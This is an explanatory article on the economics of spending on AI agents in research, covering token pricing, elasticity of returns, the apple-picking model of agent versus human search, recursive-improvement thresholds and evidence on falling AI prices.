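# Would spending on AI agents for research explode? Returns, costs and the evidence from companies and AI laboratories

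## What it means for spending on AI agents to explode

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster, with little human direction. Software companies use agents to write and repair code, and AI laboratories also use them to help develop the next generation of models. Each use costs money because running a large model uses expensive chips, and the amount varies widely. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says businesses that use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, top researchers run up costs of as much as $23,000 in a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

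Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the larger bills will become normal in research. They disagree partly because nobody has measured some of the relevant facts well, and partly because people use "explode" to mean quite different events.

### What a token bill pays for

Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes an agent fixing one failing test, a short program that checks whether other code works. The agent software sends the model its standing instructions and the programmer's request. The model returns a command to open the test file. The software runs the command, adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then issues commands, one at a time, to open the file being tested, make an edit and rerun the test. When the test passes, the model writes a short summary. The repair takes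 five requests to the model, and each contains the entire conversation up to that point.

Customers who use AI agents buy inference compute, the computing needed to run a trained model. Suppliers charge for it by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Output tokens cost roughly five times as much as input tokens, because the model produces them one at a time and each one needs a new run. Text that the server has just processed is much cheaper to send again, because the server can reuse its earlier results.

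Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and 20 cents per million for stored text. A step that re-sends 50,000 stored tokens, adds 2,000 new ones and produces 300 tokens of output costs about four cents, before a surcharge for storing the new text. About 340 such steps cost $13. Bills grow when jobs run longer or use many agents at once. Anthropic says agent teams use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the team members plan before they act, and that Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

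Research includes many long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run agents all day, often in several sessions at once. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

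### The other lines in a research budget

A laboratory has several other costs besides its token bill. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research as depending on human researchers, experimental compute, inference compute, training compute and data. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, for instance in trial training runs. Training compute, in the narrow sense, is used for the final run that produces a model for release.

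Final training runs, though well known, are a minor part of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models. They estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, machine-generated training data and models that the companies never released. These percentages exclude salaries.

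Agents also cause spending that does not appear on their token bill. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and counted every cost in dollars. In most runs, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful because the agents had continuous access to a bank of powerful chips, so the proportion may not apply to a well-run laboratory. A laboratory that counted only tokens could still miss most of what its agents cost.

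### Three things "explode" can mean

The plainest meaning is that the dollars spent on agents multiply by a large factor every year. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson finds this kind of growth in the agent use of OpenAI's researchers, which he values at the prices an outside customer would pay. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply spending about 4,000 times, so spending that is already substantial cannot grow at that pace for long.

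People may instead mean that the share of the research budget spent on agents rises, while the share spent on salaries, experiments and training runs falls.

In the most dramatic sense, an explosion is growth that feeds itself, where agents improve AI models, the improved models make better agents, and those agents improve the next models faster. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing. In their simplest model, this happens if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. If it raises the rate by less, progress continues but slows in percentage terms.

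Even fully automated research might not meet the test. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object that good ideas may become harder to find once the easy ones have been found, and that a shortage of chips for experiments could hold back even a fully automated laboratory.

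Spending on agents can explode in one of these senses without exploding in another. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year: $30 million on salaries, $50 million on experiments, $10 million on final training runs and $10 million on agents. If investors triple the budget and managers triple every line, spending on agents rises to $30 million but remains a tenth of the total. Progress may also speed up, but outside money is paying for it. Real budgets can grow this quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If agents received a fixed share of that budget, spending on them would roughly triple too.

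Now suppose that funding falls sharply. The managers cut salaries, experiments and training until total spending is $40 million, while spending on agents rises from $10 million to $12 million. The agents' share has risen from 10% to 30%, although the managers are spending only $2 million more on them.

Self-sustaining acceleration could begin without either change. The laboratory might keep its budget at $100 million and its spending on agents at $10 million, while each year's agent work made the next year's so much more productive that every doubling of capability arrived sooner than the last. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections from 2025, describes a leading company that divides its resources in roughly this way. AIs do much of the research, but running them takes only 5–10% of the company's computing, compared with 35% for their experiments and 20% for generating training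 data. The dollar figures would probably not stay flat for long, because a laboratory with rapidly improving models could earn or raise more money and buy more chips. But that increase in spending would follow the acceleration, so low spending on agents at the start would not be evidence against it.

### How much a firm should spend

How much a sensible buyer spends on agents depends on the returns curve, which plots the value obtained from them against the money spent. The curve's slope is the marginal value, the extra value from one more dollar. The slope usually falls as spending rises, which economists call diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks the low apples on a tree. The robot picks them quickly and cheaply, but fewer are within reach on a second pass, so running it twice does not double the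 harvest.

Elasticity measures the same flattening in percentages. It is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If the elasticity of value with respect to spending is 0.5, a 1% larger budget produces about 0.5% more value, and doubling the budget produces 41% more. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the budget produces only 15% more.

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, uses this measure to work out how large the bill should be. Let E be spending on agents and V = f(E) the value they produce, both in dollars. The firm wants the largest possible net gain, V − E. As long as another dollar brings in more than a dollar of value, the firm should spend it, and it should stop at the point E* where the last dollar just pays for itself:

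f′(E*) = 1

The elasticity of the curve, written ε, equals the slope times spending divided by value:

ε = f′(E) · E / V

At the best level of spending the slope is 1, so it drops out of the formula and leaves

ε = E* / V*

A firm that spends the right amount thus spends a fraction of the value it gets equal to the elasticity, ε, so each dollar spent brings in 1/ε dollars of value.

In an invented example, the curve V = 20·E^ε has elasticity ε at every level of spending. Setting its slope to 1 gives E* = (20ε)^(1/(1−ε)), and three values of ε produce very different levels of spending.

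| Elasticity (ε) | Best spending (E*) | Value (V*) | Value per dollar | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.7 | 28.3 | 5.00 | 22.6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 0.8 | about 1,050,000 | about 1,310,000 | 1.25 | about 262,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.2, the firm stops at 5.7 because going on to 10 would cost 4.3 more and bring in only 3.4. It gets five dollars of value for every dollar it spends. With an elasticity of 0.5, it spends nearly eighteen times as much and gets two dollars for each. No real curve would keep an elasticity of 0.8 up to spending of a million, but that row shows how much spending depends on how quickly returns diminish. At an elasticity of 1, the firm would never stop, because every further dollar would bring in twenty.

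In the table, the firm with the small bill also has the smallest total gain because every curve has the same multiplier of 20. If that firm's multiplier rises to 95.6 and its elasticity stays at 0.2, it spends 40 and gets 200, the same value as in the middle row for less than half the money. An outsider who saw only the bills of 40 and 100 would rank the two kinds of agent wrongly.

Cunningham and colleagues show a related result for a laboratory that buys several inputs. If the laboratory minimises its costs, and doubling every input doubles its research effort, then each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. For agents, this share is spending on agents divided by total research spending, whereas the earlier fraction was spending divided by value. A laboratory that spent 10% of its research budget on inference compute would be acting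 as if 1% more compute added 0.1% to its research effort. Outsiders cannot yet apply the formula because laboratories do not publish this share.

### Where real buyers depart from the model

The derivation assumes one buyer and one fixed curve. In practice, total spending can multiply because more firms start to buy, even if no single firm spends more. If a laboratory profits mainly from being ahead, the value of its next dollar of agent work also depends on what its competitors are spending. Better models and falling prices move the curve too, so the formula's result changes from year to year.

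The buyer also has to know the curve, which is hard to measure. METR (2026), in a note on ways to score agents, points out that performance varies with the software around the model, and that an agent may choose a different strategy if it has a larger budget. Many tests find that each doubling of spending adds about the same amount to the score. On a curve like that, the elasticity falls as spending grows, so an estimate from small budgets would overstate it at large ones. Scores also don't measure value. Going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, so value may still be rising steeply where the score has nearly levelled off. A firm that misjudges any of this will spend too much or too little, so its spending is evidence of what its managers believe about agents, and those beliefs may be wrong.

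The model also assumes that the firm keeps all the value it creates. AI companies clearly do not. Cunningham and colleagues think the companies' revenues are probably a small share of that value. In the middle row of the table, a firm that captured only half the value would cut its spending from 100 to 25, and total value would fall from 200 to 100. Spending would then be a quarter of the value, though the elasticity would still be 0.5. A firm may therefore spend little because it captures little of the value it creates, or because returns diminish steeply.

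Finally, Cunningham treats total output as the sum of what people produce and what agents produce. This simplifies the mathematics, but it is doubtful where people and agents work together. An agent that tests a good researcher's ideas may be worth much more than the same agent working alone, in which case the right amount to spend on agents depends on who directs them.

### What the disagreement is about

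Some people expect spending on agents to stay small even if they are very useful, because their returns diminish faster than people's. Others expect a surge, as cheaper and better agents make it worthwhile to do work that nobody would have paid for before. A more radical view is that automated AI research will drive its own growth and increase spending as it does. These views differ on how fast returns diminish, how much agents cost relative to people, and whether each new generation of models makes more new work worth doing than it makes existing work cheaper. The cost question is less settled than the progress of agents might suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord considers the possibility that the cost of running the best agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. Agents would then take on longer jobs every year while becoming more expensive relative to human workers.

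## The case that spending on agents stays small

Cunningham, an economist at METR, argued in April 2026 that firms may spend little on agents even when agents create a great deal of value. The evidence he had suggested that an agent usually either did a task more cheaply than a person or could not do it at all, with relatively few tasks that it could do only at a higher cost.

An invented example shows how this keeps spending on agents low. A firm has 100 tasks, each worth $1,000, and a person charges $500 for each. Agents can do 60 of them for $5 each but cannot do the other 40 at any price. The firm pays $300 for agents and $20,000 for people. Agents complete 60% of the tasks for about 1.5% of the total cost, and the firm has no reason to spend more on them.

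Now suppose that agents could also do 20 of the remaining tasks for $400 each. The firm would give them those tasks too, and its agent bill would rise from $300 to $8,300, but it would save only another $2,000. Tasks that agents do for slightly less than people add a lot to the bill but save little. If such tasks are rare, bills stay low, and an outsider who judges agents by their share of spending will underrate them. Cunningham draws the same conclusion about AI laboratories.

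His April note is a draft, and one sentence breaks off after "a classic piece of evidence", before he names the evidence. In his July 2026 survey of ways to measure agents for METR, he again draws returns flattening sooner for agents than for people. He thinks this is accurate for most tasks today, "but it could change". In METR's study of agents that optimise a small model's training, also from July, he and three colleagues expect the pattern to stop holding at some point. His argument therefore applies to agents that still fall short of people on some work, and he gives no date for when that will end.

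### Three claims that can come apart

Cunningham separates three claims:

- Agents have a lower elasticity than people at every level of spending.
- Agents have a ceiling that no budget can lift, and it lies below the ceiling for people, if people have one.
- For each task, agents are either cheaper than people or unable to do it.

He thinks the elasticity claim is probably the most useful. Testers can estimate an elasticity from the budgets that firms actually use, whereas the ceiling and cheap-or-impossible claims concern what agents could do with enormous budgets, which testers can rarely afford to test. The elasticity also sets the fraction of the value that a firm should spend.

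Returns can diminish very steeply even when many problems are neither cheap to solve nor impossible. AlphaCode, an early code-writing system from DeepMind, is an example. According to figures in METR's survey, it solved over 15% of a set of programming problems with 1,000 attempts at each, and over 30% with a million. Many of the problems were therefore neither cheap nor impossible, and the system had not clearly reached a ceiling after a million attempts. But a thousandfold increase in attempts only doubled the score, an elasticity of about 0.1 over that range.

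The AlphaCode figures can't show whether the elasticity was lower than a person's, because that comparison would require paying people to work longer and longer on the same problems. The figures also come from problems with an automatic check, where a buyer can easily discard a million wrong answers. Brown and colleagues, cited in the same survey, found that without an automatic check, common methods of choosing among a model's answers stop improving after several hundred attempts. Much research lacks such a check, so returns there may flatten earlier.

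### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty turn their comparison with an apple-picking robot into a model in which returns on agents diminish in this way. A tree stands for something that can be improved, such as a program that trains language models, and each apple on it stands for a possible improvement. People can pick apples at any height. Agents can pick only those below a certain height, and λ is the share of apples within their reach. A low apple is one that an agent can find, so some low apples may be hard for people.

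People and agents search at random. For very small amounts of spending, people find a fraction r_H of the remaining apples per unit of money, and agents find a fraction r_A of the remaining low apples. Finds become rarer as the tree empties, so spending x at rate r leaves a share e^(−r·x) unpicked. If r is 1, one unit of money leaves 37% of the apples, and a second unit leaves 37% of those, or 14%.

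Both kinds of search remove low apples, but only people remove high ones. If x_H is spending on people and x_A is spending on agents, then

apples remaining = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The term that begins with λ represents the low apples, and the term that begins with 1 − λ represents the high apples. Spending on agents does not appear in the second term, so only people can pick the high apples, however much a firm spends on agents.

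The worked numbers from here on are illustrations and do not come from Cunningham and Shetty. In these examples, r_H is 1, so one unit of money spent on people alone picks 63% of the tree. Agents have a reach of one half and a search rate of 10 unless stated otherwise.

In this model, the elasticity of apples picked with respect to spending is lower for agents than for people because agents search ten times as fast and use up the easy finds sooner. At a budget of 0.3, it is 0.16 for agents and 0.86 for people. Agents would have the lower elasticity at every budget even if they could reach the whole tree. They face a ceiling only because half the apples are too high for them to reach.

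### Why two agent runs are not worth two people

The illustration shows how little a firm gains by doubling its spending on agents. At a budget of 0.69, called the expenditure horizon, agents working alone make the same progress as people working alone, and each group picks half the fruit on the tree. With twice that budget, people pick 75%, while agents stay at 50% because they had already stripped the lower branches.

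A second run also gains little if it starts from the first run's result, because the first run has already picked the low apples. Earlier human work leaves fewer apples for everyone, but it does not change how agents compare with people, because people pick high and low apples in equal proportion. METR says the model therefore predicts that the relative performance of agents should depend on how much agent work has already gone into a problem and not on how much human work has.

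If the prediction is right, a test on a program that only people have improved could make an agent look as good as a skilled engineer, because the program may still have many easy improvements left. A firm that replaced its engineers based on this result would be disappointed by the second project on the same code.

### Agents first, then people

To divide a budget well, a firm compares what the next dollar would find. One more dollar on agents picks

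λ·r_A·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A)

and one more dollar on people picks

r_H·[λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)]

Before anyone has spent anything, these amounts are λ·r_A and r_H. If λ·r_A is larger, the firm should start with agents. Their advantage shrinks as they clear the low apples, and the firm should switch when the two amounts are equal. Setting them equal and dividing both sides by e^(−r_H·x_H) removes spending on people altogether:

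λ·r_A·e^(−r_A·x_A) = r_H·[λ·e^(−r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)]

Collecting the terms that contain x_A gives

e^(−r_A·x_A) = (1 − λ)·r_H / [λ·(r_A − r_H)]

and taking logarithms gives the threshold that Cunningham and Shetty derive:

x̄_A = (1/r_A)·ln[λ(r_A − r_H)/((1 − λ)r_H)]

The total budget does not appear in this formula. A firm spends up to x̄_A on agents and anything beyond that on people. In the illustration x̄_A is 0.22, so spending on agents is 22% of a budget of 1 and 2.2% of a budget of 10.

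The firm switches from agents to people long before its spending reaches 0.69, the budget at which agents alone and people alone would find the same amount. Agents make nearly all of their finds early, so the last dollars of a 0.69 budget spent only on agents buy almost nothing. By switching in time, a firm with a budget of 1 picks 75% of the tree, compared with 63% if it used only people and 50% if it used only agents.

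It is harder to say how much of that 75% the firm owes to agents. With their 0.22, the agents alone would pick 44% of the tree, and with their 0.78, the people alone would pick 54%. These add up to 98%, more than the 75% they pick together, because both groups would find many of the same low apples. Cunningham and Shetty point out this overlap. Cunningham's April note avoids it by adding the two groups' outputs. Where agents and people compete for the same improvements, his comparison between agents' share of value and their share of spending has no single answer.

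### Why cheaper agents can mean a smaller bill

If the price of agents falls, a dollar buys more search and r_A rises. With reach fixed at one half, the threshold moves as follows.

| Agents' search rate (r_A) | Spending on agents | Share of tree agents pick | Cost of equal progress by people | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.277 | 37.5% | 0.470 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.220 | 44.4% | 0.588 | 0.368 |
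| 100 | 0.046 | 49.5% | 0.683 | 0.637 |

From the top row to the bottom, the bill falls by five-sixths and the saving more than triples. Cheaper agents are worth running until fewer low apples remain, which raises the bill a little. But picking the apples costs so much less that the bill falls overall.

At a search rate of 2, the firm spends nothing on agents, because searching half the tree at twice the speed is no better than searching the whole tree at normal speed. As the rate increases, spending rises to a peak of about 0.28 at a rate of 4.6, then declines. A price cut therefore raises spending when agents are barely competitive and lowers it when they are already much cheaper than people.

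Greater reach always raises spending on agents, though less than one might expect. At a search rate of 10, raising reach from 0.5 to 0.99 takes spending from 0.22 to 0.68, and a reach of 0.999 takes it to 0.91. Each tenfold cut in the share of apples beyond reach adds only about 0.23. At a reach of exactly 1, the threshold disappears because there are no apples left that only people can reach. A dollar spent on agents then always finds ten times as much as a dollar spent on people, so the whole budget goes to agents.

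This sudden change partly reflects the assumption that the firm must spend its whole budget. With a reach of 0.999, agents would leave about a thousandth of the tree unpicked, and in the model all the remaining money goes to people who look for those last apples. A real firm might decide that the apples were worth less than the salaries, and employ only agents even though their reach was still below 1.

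### One jump with each model generation

Suppose that agents have picked all the apples in the lower half of the tree, and a new model raises their reach from 50% to 60% of its height. A fifth of the remaining apples become available. Agents pick them cheaply, returns fall sharply again, and the firm goes back to paying people until the next model arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect a one-time jump in progress from each generation of models. This implies that spending on agents would surge after each release and then drop until the next.

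In most economic models of AI research, a better AI permanently raises the rate of progress, either by multiplying the productivity of human researchers or by supplying additional researchers. In the apple-picking model, agents reduce the number of apples left, but people then pick the same percentage of the remainder per dollar as before. The results differ because the other models sum up the state of knowledge in one number, while Cunningham and Shetty count high and low apples separately.

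Some evidence fits the idea that new models have greater reach. McFadyen and colleagues, cited in METR's survey, found that gains between generations came mainly from greater reach and reliability rather than from doing the same tasks more efficiently. Folkerts and colleagues, who tested agents on simulated cyberattacks, think newer models have improved in both respects.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a different cause of temporary jumps, which they call growth spurts. Suppose a training run depends on two processes that each use half of the computing. If agents improve only one of them, they can cut the total computing by at most half. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process. The returns on agents' work could therefore fall even where they still had ideas and no improvement was beyond their reach.

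#### How large a jump is worth

Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of what agents could contribute to a well-studied optimisation problem as of March 2026. Early in their paper they estimate about one week of professional labour, and later they estimate around a month, which they call a "very loose reading of the evidence". For the one-week figure they cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that an AI had made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on one task. The one-week figure is better supported, but the evidence for it is still weak because it is one person's tentative estimate for one task.

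At $150 an hour, the wage METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, a week of labour costs $6,000 and a month about $25,000. A firm should not spend more than this on agents to do the same work. Either sum is small beside a laboratory's budget, but a laboratory may have thousands of such problems. For each generation of models, a thousand of them would justify spending up to $6 million at the weekly figure or $25 million at the monthly one.

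#### Looking for jumps in public records

If agents have advanced many fields, records of discoveries should show some sign of it. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), by Cunningham and Nate Rush, compares the pace of public discoveries before and after January 2026. The results differ sharply by field.

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven long-running optimisation problems, including chess software and file compression. This surprised them, because a research team had reported in January that a simple model, run at trivial cost, beat the best known results on all five problems it tried. AI laboratories may be keeping some discoveries secret, or the jumps may be real but small, which would be consistent with the apple-picking model.

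The search for security flaws in software may be an exception. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. The records link 15 of the 36 to AI, and 12 of those 15 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. That is consistent with agents making the easier discoveries. But Cunningham and Rush suggest that discoveries may have risen so steeply simply because people spent heavily on the search. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing flaws. If large sums keep producing useful discoveries, spending in this field need not stay small.

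Recent results in mathematics suggest that the range of problems AI can solve is not fixed. Earlier in 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described AI as solving the easiest of the many problems posed by Paul Erdős, and thought the next big advance in models might let it solve a few more. By August, AI had helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, one of eighteen problems that Stephen Smale listed in 1998 for the next century.

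Even a smooth record of progress would not refute the one-time-jump prediction. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smooth because companies release models often and constantly update the software around them, and because agents also help people with their own work. This is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to test with data on total progress. A better test would follow one model on one problem as spending rises, then do the same with its successor.

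The premise that agents find only shallow improvements is also unsettled. METR (2026) classified winning entries in a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model and found no deep idea among the four that credited an AI agent. But those four closely resembled recent entries by people, and each also credited a human.

### Where the premises could fail

The model leaves out the possibility that human discoveries create work for agents. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune a small model's training program for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. Many of these changes adjusted numerical settings. When people invent a new training method, they create new settings to adjust. Each human discovery therefore gives agents more easy improvements to find, and the firm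 has reason to pay for agents again.

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this and give it as another reason for progress to look smooth. It also weakens the case that spending stays small. If every discovery refilled the lower branches, the firm in the illustration would spend 0.22 on agents each time, or 2.2 a year if there were ten discoveries a year. Spending would still depend on the pace of human discovery, so it could grow steadily without exploding.

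The model covers only agents that work alone, but people also work with agents. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to matter more as replacements for people in the long run, but they are unsure how far that shift has gone. When a programmer uses an agent all day, each hour of work adds to the bill, and there is no threshold at which the firm should stop. This spending can still remain small compared with the programmer's salary.

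METR expects a person with an agent to outperform either one alone if the person chooses well when to use the agent, but people do not always choose well. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Those tools are now old, and METR would like to see new experiments that compare people with and without agents at several budgets.

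Another doubtful premise is that people search at random. In the model, they keep inspecting the lower branches after agents have cleared them, whereas real researchers can look elsewhere. Cunningham and Shetty say they are unsure whether this would significantly change their conclusions, but a simple variation suggests it would change one of them. Suppose people ignore the lower half of the tree and so find high apples twice as fast. The firm should then spend 0.16 on agents at the start and another 0.20 for every 1.00 it spends on people, because as the high apples run out, it becomes worthwhile to send agents back for the last low ones.

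With a total budget of 3, spending on agents is now 0.63 instead of 0.22. It no longer has a fixed limit, and its share of a very large budget settles at about a sixth. Spending on agents still falls when they get cheaper. If the search rate rises to 100, it drops to 0.10 with the same total budget of 3.

The most important premise is that reach stays below 1. Cunningham and Shetty state it with the words "at least for now", and they also build a version of the model in which reach can grow. In that version the tree represents AI research itself, and picking apples makes the next generation of agents taller. Each generation strips everything it can reach. Once the total harvest has passed a minimum, each further unit of apples adds β to the next generation's height. With agents alone doing the work, improvement sustains itself if

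f(λ)·β > 1

where f(λ) is the density of apples at the agents' present height. In other words, raising reach by one point must expose enough apples to raise the next generation's reach by more than one point. If apples are sparse at that height, agents stall there and wait for people. If they are dense, reach can pass 1, and agents can then find improvements that no person could.

Nobody has measured that density. Cunningham and colleagues list the apple-picking model among the best evidence against an acceleration in AI progress. But in METR (2026), a July note on their work, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that the evidence for any of the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out is not overwhelming. They "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration, in which the main premise of Cunningham's case for small spending would fail.

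Being able to find every discovery in a given pool would not be enough to make spending on agents explode, because the pool is limited. Suppose agents have that ability and a firm keeps spending until another dollar would find less than a dollar's worth. If the whole pool is worth 100, the firm spends 0.69. If it is worth 1,000, the firm spends 0.92, so ten times the value raises spending by only a third. Fast, cheap agents finish a single pool before they cost very much. Spending would become large only if firms had many more pools worth searching.

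## The case that cheaper and better agents make spending surge

Those who expect a surge think firms have far more work for agents than they pay for. Lower prices make more of that work worth buying, and better agents can do more of it. Spending rises if firms pay more for this new work than they save on the old.

### From coal to tokens

The argument dates from 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Watt's steam engine needed less coal for each task, yet coal consumption had soared (Fortune, 2026). Suppose an engine halves the coal needed to pump a tonne of water out of a mine. If mine owners pump as much water as before, they burn half the coal. But if deeper mines become profitable and the owners pump three times as much water, they burn 50% more coal than before.

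Whether a price cut raises or lowers total spending depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, even though people buy more in both cases. Growth in token use is therefore weak evidence for a surge in spending. If the price falls 13-fold, use has to rise more than 13-fold for spending to increase.

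Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, applies Jevons's argument to agents. He told Fortune that as tokens get cheaper, companies "don't spend less but instead run more AI agents". Fortune reports that token prices have fallen more than 90% since 2023, and that spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Because the two figures cover different periods, they can't be used to calculate how strongly demand responds to price.

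Daly's *Why AI Spending Is Soaring* (2026) reports a similar view from Luis Solano of Huron Consulting Group, who says the laboratories' price war "is not reducing spending". It also quotes Elon Musk, who told SpaceX's investors that AI will need a thousand times more bandwidth because "there will be far more agents than people". But Musk's company sells AI, and his forecast was about bandwidth rather than spending.

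The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that AI coding costs will overtake the average developer's salary by 2028, but its reasoning differs from Jevons's because it expects model prices to rise. If demand were elastic and nothing else changed, higher prices would reduce total spending. Gartner's forecast depends on more developers becoming heavy users regardless of price.

### What a price cut does to the best budget

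Cunningham's rule for the best budget can show how large the effect might be. The working below is an illustration and does not come from his note. With a general multiplier k in place of the 20 in the earlier example, the constant-elasticity curve is V = k·E^ε and the best budget is

E* = (kε)^(1/(1−ε))

If agent work becomes p times cheaper, E dollars buy what pE dollars bought before:

V = k·(pE)^ε = p^ε·k·E^ε

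The only change is that the multiplier has risen from k to p^ε·k. Putting the new multiplier into the formula for E* shows that the best budget changes by the factor

p^(ε/(1−ε))

Each dollar also buys p times as much work, so the amount of work grows by a factor of p^(1/(1−ε)), and the elasticity of demand is 1/(1−ε). For a 13-fold fall in price, Epoch AI's estimate for one year, the results are:

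| Elasticity of returns (ε) | Elasticity of demand | Growth in work bought | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 25-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 | 169-fold | 13-fold |
| 0.8 | 5 | about 371,000-fold | about 28,600-fold |

For any ε between 0 and 1, the elasticity of demand is above 1, so anyone who draws the returns curve this way has assumed that price cuts raise spending and left open only by how much.

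The spending growth implied by the bottom row cannot last long. A firm that spent $1 million on agents would spend $28.6 billion a year later and $816 trillion the year after that, several times the output of the world economy. The value it got from the agents would have to grow just as fast, because on this curve the best budget is a fixed fraction of value.

Suppliers could not keep up either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Even if models also became 13 times more efficient, the chips could do only about 60 times as much work. If all buyers responded as in the middle row, they would already want more than that. They would bid against each other for chips, and the price would fall more slowly.

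### How fast the price is falling

Epoch AI's estimate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks at different dates over three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

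Across the benchmarks, the cost of achieving a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The rate depended more on how long ago a model had first reached the score. The cost fell 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

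The decline is sometimes uneven. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), the cost of a given result on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The rate also varies widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by Erol and colleagues that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

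Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Firms pay for finished jobs, which may take many more tokens than exam questions. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models, adjusted for quality, and finds that prices roughly halved each year. But the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, raised the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

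The choice of price series therefore matters as much as the elasticity. Using Zhu's quality-adjusted index, the table's three rows would show spending growing 1.2-fold, 2.1-fold and 19-fold a year, whereas using the price per completed task, price changes would not make spending grow at all. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data shifts it by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a measured fall of 0.73.

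### Work that no budget could buy

The second part of the case is that agents can do a growing range of work, since a price cut has no effect on work they cannot do. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

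In thirteen months, the share of these projects that the best agent could complete to a professional standard grew more than sixteenfold. It can grow only another 2.4-fold before it reaches 100%. The index covers projects that clients had already paid people to do, so clients may spend less when agents take them over. For spending to surge, agents would have to be hired for work that nobody buys today.

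An invented example shows how such work could enter the budget. Suppose the earlier firm, which pays people $20,000 and agents $300 for its 100 tasks, also has 2,000 small jobs worth $100 each. It has never done them, because a person would charge $500 for each and its present agents fail at them. A new model can then do them for $80 each. The agent bill rises from $300 to $160,300, and agents go from about 1.5% of the firm's spending to almost 90%. The firm gains only $40,000 from the new jobs.

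If the price then falls 13-fold, the same 2,000 jobs cost about $12,300 and the gain rises to nearly $188,000. The improvement in reach caused spending to surge, and the price cut reversed most of the increase. The firm would have to find 26,000 such jobs to keep its spending at the level before the price cut.

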